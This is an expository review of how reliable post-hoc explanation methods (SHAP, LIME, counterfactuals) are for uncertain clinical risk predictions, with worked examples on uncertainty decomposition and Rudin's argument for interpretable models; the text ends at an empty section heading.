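# Post-hoc explanations of uncertain clinical predictions: how reliable they are

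## What makes a prognosis uncertain, and what makes an explanation reliable

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability of a health outcome from a patient's recorded data, such as age, blood pressure and test results. Diagnostic models estimate whether the patient already has a condition, while prognostic models estimate whether an outcome will occur in the future. General practitioners in the UK use QRISK3, a prognostic model, to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and decide whether to offer statins. Researchers publish thousands of clinical prediction models each year. Some are regression equations, and others use machine learning methods called "black boxes" because their calculations are too large or complex for a person to follow.

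Software can add an explanation to a black-box model's prediction, typically a short list of the factors that raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk. These explanations are called "post-hoc" because a separate procedure computes them after the model has been trained. Researchers disagree about what to do when the prediction is uncertain. Some would replace black boxes with models that people can read directly, while others think an approximate explanation is still worth having. A third group would explain only the confident predictions, and a fourth would attach a margin of error to every explanation. Much of the disagreement depends on what "uncertain" and "reliable" mean, and both words have several senses.

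### Two meanings of a 50% risk

A model's risk estimate is the probability of the event among people who share the patient's predictor values, as Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. Different predictors put the same patient in a different group with a different risk, so in their view a truly individual risk does not exist.

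When a model puts a patient's risk of dying within a year at 50%, the doctor can't tell from the number alone why the prognosis is uncertain. The developers may have had data on thousands of similar patients, half of whom died. The estimate is then about as good as the recorded data allow, but nobody could tell from those data whether the next such patient will die. Or the developers may have had data on almost no similar patients, and 50% is just what their formula produces. Another sample of patients, or an equally defensible formula, might then have produced 10% or 90%.

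Uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because patients with the same recorded data have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or an unsettled choice of model, and more data could reduce it. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* contains clear examples of both. The estimated probability of sensitisation was 0.443 for people with mid-range levels of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell), because some people with those markers are sensitised and others are not. The estimate for people with low IgE and a markedly raised eosinophil count rested on only 36 participants and was considerably more uncertain.

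### Putting numbers on the two parts

Machine learning researchers usually measure the split with Shannon entropy, which expresses how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability $p$,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This equals 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, as for a fair coin, and falls to 0 when the event is certain or impossible. To apply it, a developer trains several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and scores the patient with each. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the version for $M$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and mean prediction $\bar p$:

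$$\text{total} = H(\bar p), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}.$$

If a model is correct, any entropy left in its prediction must come from chance in the outcome, so the average of that entropy over the models is used as the aleatoric part. The rest of the total entropy exists only because the models' predictions differ. This part is a mutual information, the amount one would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right.

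Consider two invented patients, each scored by five models.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from the five models | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Mean risk | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 0.9994 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0.0006 bits | 0.32 bits |

For patient B, the risks of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of 0.47 bits, the risks of 0.2 and 0.8 each have 0.72, and the risk of 0.5 has 1. Their average is 0.68, so 0.32 bits of the 1-bit total are epistemic. Patient A's five entropies are all above 0.998, so almost none of A's uncertainty is epistemic. Anyone who saw only the mean risk, or only the total uncertainty, could not tell the two patients apart. But more training data of the same kind would do little for A's estimate, while it might change B's a lot.

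Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra behind these figures but doubt that it measures what people think it measures. Patient B's 0.68 bits is an average over models that cannot all be right. If the model that gave 0.1 is correct, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and if the model that gave 0.5 is correct, it is 1 bit, so the average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. A spread of risks running evenly from 0 to 1, the usual way to represent knowing nothing, has only about 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, which is less than patient B has. An ensemble in which half the models give 0 and half give 1 scores the maximum of 1 bit, even though it excludes every risk in between. The measure is better for comparing patients than for showing how little a model's developers know about any one of them.

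Close agreement among models also does not guarantee that epistemic uncertainty is low. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), a theoretical preprint, proves that in two idealised training regimes the spread within an ensemble depends on the training procedure and not on how much remains unknown. In one of them, the models converge on the same answer while epistemic uncertainty persists. Patient A's tight cluster could therefore mean that the risk really is 50%, or that five models with the same training are making the same mistake.

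Young's main result is that defining epistemic uncertainty as "reducible by more data" works only if one says which data. Suppose every training patient comes from one group, and outcomes in a second group depend on a fact about which the first group's data carry no information. For a patient in the second group, the mutual information stays at one bit however many patients from the first group the developers add, but a single observed outcome from the second group would reduce it to zero. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the related point that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and the inputs. For example, if a new blood test separated the patients who die from those who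 survive, a model that used it could resolve part of patient A's apparently irreducible uncertainty.

### How much risk estimates vary in practice

The best clinical measurement of this spread comes from diagnosis rather than prognosis. Barreñada and colleagues repeatedly estimated the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant for the same 100 real patients, using models that differed in ways a reasonable developer might choose. They varied the type of model (logistic regression or two methods built from decision trees), the handling of missing values, the definitions of some measurements, and the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They ran each of the 594 resulting scenarios on 100 random training samples, which produced 59,400 models at each sample size. The larger samples were synthetic, generated from real patient records.

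When only the random sample changed, more data narrowed the spread of risk estimates, consistent with the textbook definition. The range that held the middle 95% of a patient's estimates averaged 0.22 with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When all the other choices varied too, the average range with 10,000 training patients was 0.39, and for one patient it reached 0.99. At the common referral threshold of 10% risk, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority, barely below the 12% with 400 training patients.

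This happened even though the models discriminated very well on average, ranking a patient with cancer above one without more than nine times in ten. The 0.39 depends on which variations the researchers chose to test. Barreñada and colleagues think it is probably too low, in part because they never changed the set of six predictors. Patient B's five scores are extreme but plausible.

### The case for showing the uncertainty

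Most models give the doctor a single number. Riley, Collins and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (*BMJ*, 2025) that this should change. They compare two tools for patients with traumatic brain injury. The IMPACT tool gives a risk without an interval. The CRASH tool gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that interval is consistent with a high risk, so a doctor can act on the estimate. If the interval had run from 0.081 to 0.891, the same 0.59 would have been close to useless for this patient.

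Their example from heart attack care shows where such intervals come from. They built two models of 30-day mortality with the same method and the same eight candidate predictors, one on 40,830 patients and the other on a random 500 of them. They then used the bootstrap, in which they redrew the development data at random with replacement, refitted the model and recorded the patient's new risk. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the spread of the recorded risks is the patient's uncertainty distribution. For one patient, the small model gave a risk of 0.24 with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which is fairly low to very high. Without the interval, the doctor could not have seen from the output how uncertain the estimate was.

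Riley and colleagues want the intervals so that reviewers and regulators can spot models built on too little data, auditors can see whether estimates are less certain for under-represented groups, and doctors and patients can decide together to set a very uncertain estimate aside. Patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. There are also serious objections. With a risk of 0.3, nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 30 in 100, and critics see an interval around that risk as one complication too many. Some also fear that it will make patients anxious and less trusting of their doctors. Riley and colleagues concede much of this. They want models to quantify the uncertainty, but they do not want doctors to report it to every patient by default.

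A bootstrap interval of this kind also captures only the effect of drawing a different sample, along with any selection of predictors inside the fitting procedure. It leaves out the effect of using another type of model, another hospital or another way of measuring a tumour. In the ovarian study, with 10,000 training patients, the sampling part was about a tenth of the total range. A narrow interval is a good sign, but the estimate could still change under different modelling choices.

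### Calibration, thresholds and wide intervals

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. Evaluators check this by plotting observed against predicted risk in new patients. In one such check of a model for breast cancer recurrence, reproduced by Riley and colleagues, patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk somewhere between about 25% and 45%, so the model was probably underestimating their risk.

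Calibration is a property of groups, and it gives little information about one patient's estimate. If a model gave a thousand patients like A and a thousand like B a 50% chance of the event, and half of all two thousand had it, the calibration plot would look perfect at that point, whatever the other four models predicted for the patients like B.

People use "uncertain" for at least three features of a single risk estimate, and the features often part company.

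- **Closeness to 0.5.** A risk near 0.5 leaves the outcome close to a coin toss.
- **Closeness to a treatment threshold.** A risk near the point at which doctor and patient would act leaves the decision finely balanced.
- **A wide interval around the risk.** A wide interval means that the estimate itself might have been quite different.

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) show in *Second opinion needed* that a predicted risk further from 50% can have a wider interval. They fitted logistic regression models to 1,000 bootstrap versions of a heart disease dataset and compared the predictions for two patients. One had a mean risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the other had a mean risk of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Software that flagged only predictions near 50% would have flagged the first patient, although the second patient's estimate was less dependable.

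A decision can be uncertain when the estimated risk is close to the threshold for acting on it. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation puts his risk at 0.051, just above that threshold, but the mean of his uncertainty distribution is 0.047, just below it. The two estimates lead to different decisions, even though both are far from 0.5 and have an entropy of only about 0.3 bits. The same interval can also matter to one person and not to another. In another of their examples, the estimated risk is 0.005, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably ignore the upper end, while a healthy man of 40 might want more tests.

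In real cohorts these features overlap, so they are easy to confuse. In *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a study of coronary artery disease, the method flagged 60% of intermediate-risk patients as uncertain. It also flagged some low-risk patients, who had substantially more events than the low-risk patients with confident predictions. The flag looks like a useful warning, but part of the gap may reflect higher underlying risk rather than uncertainty. One patient the study gives as an example had a predicted risk of 0.36, which is not low.

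### Three tests of an explanation

A prediction tool can give a doctor reasons along with a risk in two broad ways. It can use a transparent model, such as a points score or an additive model, whose calculation a person can follow. Or it can use a black box with a post-hoc explanation, most often produced by a method called SHAP or one called LIME. The border between readable and unreadable models is blurred. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that a regression with hundreds of inputs can be too complex for anyone to follow, and that a model one person finds clear may be opaque to another.

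*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found that only 16 reported any explanation method or interpretable approach. It concluded that using SHAP, LIME or a readable model did not in itself make the explanations meaningful, stable or useful. An explanation can fail in three separate ways.

**Is it faithful to the model?** Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Suppose a black-box model raises the risk for a certain drug only when the patient's kidneys are failing. A list with one number per factor cannot easily show that combination, so a reader could easily conclude that the drug is dangerous for everyone. Carriero and colleagues warn that post-hoc methods tend to favour what people can understand over a completely correct account, so they may leave out the complex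 patterns that justified using a complex model. Disagreement between methods is one warning sign. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) reports that two popular methods identified different features as important when tested on models trained with real clinical data. Neither list can therefore be a complete account of what the model did.

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when the input changes slightly or the computation is repeated. If the order of the listed reasons changes because a patient's systolic blood pressure is 139 instead of 141, or because the explanation was computed a second time, a doctor has little basis for relying on the list. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness. A program that gave "age" as the main reason for every patient would be perfectly stable and often wrong. And if the model itself treats patients differently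 on either side of a cut-off at 140, a faithful explanation has to change there, which makes it less stable.

Carriero and colleagues used a simulation to test whether an explanation of a model's prediction is also true of the disease. They set the causes themselves, so they knew what the real ones were. In the simulation, smoking causes hypertension, and hypertension, older age and diabetes each cause kidney disease. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. They trained a black-box model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, giving it smoking, hypertension, age and insulin, but not diabetes. On 100,000 new simulated patients, its predicted risks were well calibrated and its discrimination was good. They then computed SHAP values for the patients in the training data.

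The results would mislead anyone who treated the associations as causes. Insulin had the strongest association with the outcome because it was a proxy for the missing diabetes diagnosis. Smoking mattered least because the model already had the hypertension that smoking causes. Older age appeared to lower the risk because all the patients were in hospital. Old people are there for many reasons, so a younger inpatient was more likely to have kidney disease. The model and SHAP made no error, since each pattern was in the data, but a doctor who stopped a patient's insulin because of these results would do harm. Readers of a transparent model can make the same mistake, because regression coefficients also describe associations in the development data.

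The two kinds of uncertainty affect these tests differently. For patient A, the five models give almost the same risk, and an explanation of any one of them could in principle be faithful and stable. It still could not show why this patient will die and another with identical records will not. For patient B, the problem starts when the hospital chooses one of the five models, perhaps the one that gives a risk of 0.2. The software may explain that prediction accurately and consistently, but the explanation would not show that another model, equally good across all patients, gives 0.8 for different reasons.

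## How post-hoc explanations are computed for one patient

Explanation software starts with a trained model and one patient's record. In their general form, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods need no access to the model's internals. They alter parts of the record, run the model on the altered versions and summarise how the predicted risk changes. SHAP and LIME turn these changes into attributions, which measure how much each input moved the prediction. Counterfactual methods search for a similar case that would have received a different prediction.

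### SHAP divides up the distance from the average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the patient's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP credits each input with the change in the prediction when its value becomes known.

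Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills in the inputs it is treating as unknown. It keeps the patient's other values, takes the missing ones from a set of reference patients (the "background data"), runs the model on each combination and averages the results.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death in intensive care from age and lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. The average predicted risk is 0.10. For this patient, the predicted risk is 0.30 given only age, 0.20 given only lactate, and 0.50 given both. The credit for age depends on whether age or lactate is added first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

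| Order | Added by age | Added by lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Lactate first | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the attribution) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two attributions add up to 0.40, the whole distance from the average risk to this patient's risk. For any set $F$ of inputs, the attribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

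Here $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these values meet three requirements at once: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets an attribution of zero, and an input's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof is a good argument for the formula, but it does not specify how to calculate $v(S)$, and much of the dispute about SHAP is over that calculation.

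The SHAP values also don't show that age and lactate interact. Separately, age adds 0.20 to the average risk and lactate adds 0.10, but together they add 0.40. SHAP splits the extra 0.10 equally between them. A model that predicted a risk of 0.35 from age alone and 0.25 from lactate alone would have no interaction but the same attributions.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction, measured by how well that set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted size, even when computed exactly, but become informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. The theorem concerns what one explanation reveals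 about the whole model, which may matter more to an auditor than to a doctor with one patient. But the age and lactate example shows that the ambiguity can affect a single patient too.

### Rare outcomes and the meaning of the total

The property that makes SHAP convenient is additivity:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

A patient's attributions add up to the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. When the outcome is rare, this total can be very different from the prediction's distance from 0.5. If the average is 10%, the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 50% add up to 0.40. On a chart they look like strong evidence of a bad outcome, although at 50% the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, the attributions add up to zero. Age might add 0.06 and a normal lactate subtract 0.06, or every attribution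 might be close to zero. The chart then looks as if the model had no information about the patient, when its prediction may be based on thousands of similar patients, nine in ten of whom survived.

Because of additivity, the totals also don't show the difference between the earlier patients A and B. The five models agreed closely about A and disagreed widely about B, but a model that put both at 50% would give both a total of 0.40. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, a patient's total can only range from −0.10 to 0.90. Reasons for reassurance therefore look small next to reasons for alarm, even when the reassurance is well founded.

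The developer can change the average by choosing different reference patients. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 variables, using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays in which 8.8% of the patients died. They computed SHAP values with two reference groups, one with the original 8.8% death rate and one with a 50% death rate. In their view, a reference group of mostly survivors sets the baseline too low for patients who died and probably inflates their attributions. Using the balanced group removed most of the odd points from their plots, such as an age attribution that went against the general trend of risk rising with age. The most and least important variables stayed much the same.

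However, Liu and colleagues judged a point odd when it broke the general trend, and a correct attribution for an unusual patient could also break it. Balancing also changes the group that the patient is compared with. If the average prediction in the balanced group were 0.45, the attributions for age and lactate would add up to 0.05 instead of 0.40. Both totals would be correct, but the 0.05 would be measured against a mix of patients that no hospital ward has.

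### LIME fits a straight line near the patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* For cases close to one patient's, LIME approximates the black-box model with a linear model that a person can read. The software does this in four steps.

1. It makes a large number of altered copies of the patient's record, for example by switching some of the symptoms off at random.
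2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the patient.
4. It selects a few inputs and fits a linear model to the recorded risks, so that errors on similar copies count most.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

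$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z')\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The black box's prediction for a copy $z$ is $f(z)$, and $z'$ is the same copy in simplified form, such as a list of symptoms marked present or absent. $D$ measures how far the copy is from the patient, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ limits the number of inputs in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. They also used LIME with 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

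The choice of $\sigma$ can determine whether a feature appears important. For example, a model might give a risk of 0.10 to everyone with a lactate below 4 and 0.50 to everyone above it. For a patient with a lactate of 4.5, a small $\sigma$ puts nearly all the weight on copies above 4, where the risk is flat, so lactate gets an attribution near zero. A larger $\sigma$ also gives weight to copies below 4, so the fitted line slopes upwards and lactate becomes the main reason given for the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) also reports widely varying estimates of importance from local linear models, even with a single variable.

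Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to the patient. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the model and showing the result to the user. For a patient near a sharp threshold in the model, this measurement would be at least as useful as the list of reasons.

LIME and SHAP are closer than they look. Lundberg and Lee found that one particular set of weights makes LIME's regression return the Shapley values, and a widely used version called Kernel SHAP works this way. For a model with $M$ inputs, a copy that keeps $s$ of the patient's values gets the weight

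$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)},$$

which is largest when the copy keeps almost none of the values or almost all of them. With LIME's usual weights, the attributions need not add up to the patient's prediction.

### Counterfactuals search for a different prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a statement such as "with a lactate of 2, the predicted risk would have been below 10%". The usual aims are to stay close to the patient and to change few inputs, which *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) lists as proximity and sparsity. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered record $x'$ by solving

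$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards a chosen target $y'$, and the second keeps the record close to the original. The software increases $\lambda$ until the prediction is close enough to the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input $k$ varies across the dataset, so a change counts as small if people often differ by that much. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so the software starts it from several random points and keeps the best result.

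The explanation depends heavily on the distance formula. One test used a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the researchers looked for a record with an average prediction. A plain squared distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. The scaled distance left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

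The same researchers trained a small neural network to predict diabetes in women of Pima heritage, using eight inputs. They then searched for changes to the inputs that would give a risk score of 0.5. For one woman, they found that a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 would give a score of 0.51. This result describes how the network responds when insulin changes and glucose and body mass index stay the same. A real patient might not be able to change her insulin without changing the other two.

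*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduces DiCE, a method that returns several counterfactuals because a single one may depend on something nobody can change. DiCE adds a reward for cases that differ from one another. Its search starts at random and stops after at most 5,000 steps, so some of the cases it returns may not change the prediction. It can also suggest impossible combinations, such as a higher degree with a lower age, unless the user filters them out.

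In the only clinical test among the published checks, the average share of DiCE's counterfactual cases that changed the prediction ranged from 68% to 99% on a hospital triage dataset. The same paper, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), reports an average of 100% on two loan datasets in all five settings. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, nevertheless describes DiCE as well suited to healthcare.

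Mothilal and colleagues point out that a valid counterfactual is always true of the model, because its prediction comes from the model itself. LIME explanations don't have this guarantee. But if a counterfactual leaves age unchanged, age may still have mattered. Günther and colleagues add that only the nearest possible counterfactual would guarantee that every closer case gets the same classification as the patient. Practical software runs a local search, which finds a case with a different result but not necessarily the nearest one. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, avoid unrealistic cases by using the nearest real person in the training data with a different label.

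For uncertain predictions, the target needs to be chosen as carefully as the search is done. A target of 50% is of little use to a doctor who treats at a predicted risk of 10%. When the prediction is close to the treatment threshold, the explanation can be almost uninformative. In Riley and colleagues' biopsy example, the man's predicted risk was only just above his threshold, so a tiny change in one measurement would move it below.

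### Where the errors come from

More computation removes some of the errors in an explanation but leaves others untouched.

| Source of error | Methods affected | Does more computation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | All three | Largely for SHAP and LIME; it helps counterfactual searches, without a guarantee |
| Choice of reference patients | SHAP | It removes the luck of the draw, but the choice of group remains |
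| Correlated inputs | All three | No |
| Probability or log-odds scale | SHAP and LIME | No |
| The model's epistemic uncertainty | All three | No |

Exact SHAP values require evaluating every subset of the inputs, and 21 inputs have more than two million subsets, so general-purpose SHAP software evaluates a random selection. LIME draws random copies of the record, and counterfactual searches start from random points. A doctor who runs any of these methods twice may therefore get different answers. With enough samples, the differences in SHAP and LIME become negligible, although extra copies don't help determine the right value of $\sigma$. More starting points may produce a closer counterfactual, but they don't guarantee that it is the closest.

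The reference patients are usually a random sample too. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this affects the attributions, again with MIMIC-III. The researchers drew 100 different reference groups of 100 patients each and used every group to explain the same network's predictions for 13,476 admissions. They then repeated this with larger groups. The variance of the lactate attributions, added up over all admissions, fell from 22.63 with 100 reference patients to 3.05 with 1,000. On the probability scale that the study's formulas use, this means the typical standard deviation fell from about 0.04 to 0.015. For age, it fell from about 0.11 to 0.03. With 100 reference patients, the number that the SHAP software's documentation suggests, another draw could easily move an age attribution of 0.25 by 0.11.

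The ranking of variables across all patients remained less stable than the attributions might suggest. Agreement between rankings rose only from 0.43 to 0.64, where 1 means an identical order, and variables in the middle of the list changed places most. The study covers only one network and one database, but enlarging the reference group is a simple remedy because computing time grows only in proportion to the group's size. It is still unclear whether the group should contain all admissions, only patients of the same age, or equal numbers of patients who survived and died.

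Correlated inputs, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, cause a deeper problem. If the systolic value is known and the diastolic is not, the software can fill in the diastolic value in two ways. Marginal averaging uses diastolic values from all the reference patients, which can produce combinations that no living person has. Conditional averaging uses only values from patients with a similar systolic pressure. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averaging but approximated it with marginal averaging, which is easier to compute. According to Günther and colleagues, most users still get the marginal version. The conditional version needs the joint distribution of the inputs, which *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes is never known exactly in practice. Estimating it requires more patients and more computing time.

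In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a small example to argue for marginal averaging. A model's output depends only on the first of two yes/no inputs, but in the data the two always agree, and each is "yes" half the time. When both are "yes", the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Marginal averaging attributes the whole 0.5 to the first input, while conditional averaging attributes 0.25 to each, although the model never uses the second.

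Conditional averaging can surprise the reader even when the model uses both inputs. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) takes a model that simply adds two inputs, $x_1 + x_2$, each with mean 0 and with correlation $\rho$ between them. The conditional attribution of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \left(1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,x_2,$$

and the second follows by swapping the two. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a patient with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Marginal averaging gives attributions of 1 and 0, which is what the model did. Conditional averaging gives 1.4 and −0.4. The second input counts as reassuring because a patient with such a high first value would normally have a high second value as well.

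Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the question. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on a US health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Marginal averaging gave body mass index no credit, while conditional averaging gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model used. That credit is misleading for someone checking the model but may be helpful for someone studying the disease. In a second test, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 than marginal averaging did. They also found that sampled conditional values take longer to settle when the inputs are more strongly correlated. More computing time fixes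 that delay, but someone still has to choose which question the explanation should answer. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version based on the causal relations among the inputs, which have to be known first.

The developer also chooses the output scale, which is easier to overlook. SHAP works for any numerical output, so it can be applied to the probability or to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the reference group in the age and lactate example is a single patient with a risk of 0.10. On the log-odds scale, the attributions are then about 1.37 for age and 0.83 for lactate, adding up to 2.20. The ratio between them hardly changes, but the interaction almost disappears. Age adds 1.35 if it comes first and 1.39 if it comes second, compared with 0.20 and 0.30 on the probability scale. With three or more inputs, changing the scale can also change the order of the list.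 An attribution of 1.37 is also hard to interpret without the baseline, because it would raise a patient's risk from 10% to about 30%, or from 50% to about 80%. More computation can't settle which scale to use, so the chart should state it.

The model's epistemic uncertainty remains even if the software handles everything else perfectly. Patient B's five risks ran from 0.1 to 0.9. If each model had an average prediction of 0.10, additivity would require B's attributions to add up to between 0 and 0.8, depending on the model, and the doctor would see only one of these sets. Patient A's totals would range only from 0.38 to 0.42, though equally accurate models could still divide the same total differently. Zhu and colleagues note that an explanation describes the model, so it may be irrelevant to a patient unlike those in the training data. Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP can put an interval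 around each attribution, but running them longer on the same model does not show what a different training sample would have produced. The developer has to refit the model and explain it again to see that.

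## The view that high-stakes models should be transparent by design

Some researchers would avoid the errors of post-hoc explanation by not using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. If people can read the model's own calculation, they don't need a second procedure to approximate it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view, drawing mostly on medicine and criminal justice.

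### Why a faithful explanation would replace the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of what a black box does. If the second model reproduced everything, the hospital could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that accompanies a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor can't tell whether the next patient is one of them. Rudin concludes that the doctor can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

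Even perfect agreement on the predictions would not show that an explanation model works like the black box, because two models can reach the same answer from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a linear model that uses race can approximate a program that doesn't. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well be such a program. In a hospital, an explanation could attribute a prediction to insulin when the black box had used only the diagnosis of diabetes. Rudin would rather call such outputs "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

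Her other arguments are more practical. A doctor often knows something that is not in the record, such as that the patient stopped taking a prescribed drug last month. The doctor can see that a transparent model leaves this out, and can adjust the risk. Judging how large the adjustment should be is much harder with a black box. Long lists of inputs also lead to typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake. A hospital that adds an explanation to a black box also has two models to check for faults instead of one.

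Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She also wrote that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. This is an empirical claim, separate from the argument about faithfulness.

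That argument is strongest against explanations that use a second model to imitate the first. LIME's fitted line is close to this. The argument applies less well to exact SHAP values, which correctly answer a narrow question about the model, and to valid counterfactuals, which are always true of it. Rudin objects that explanations of this sort can leave out too much. Her example is a heat map that marks the parts of a photograph a neural network relied on. The map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither showed why the network preferred one label to the other.

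### Apparent understanding

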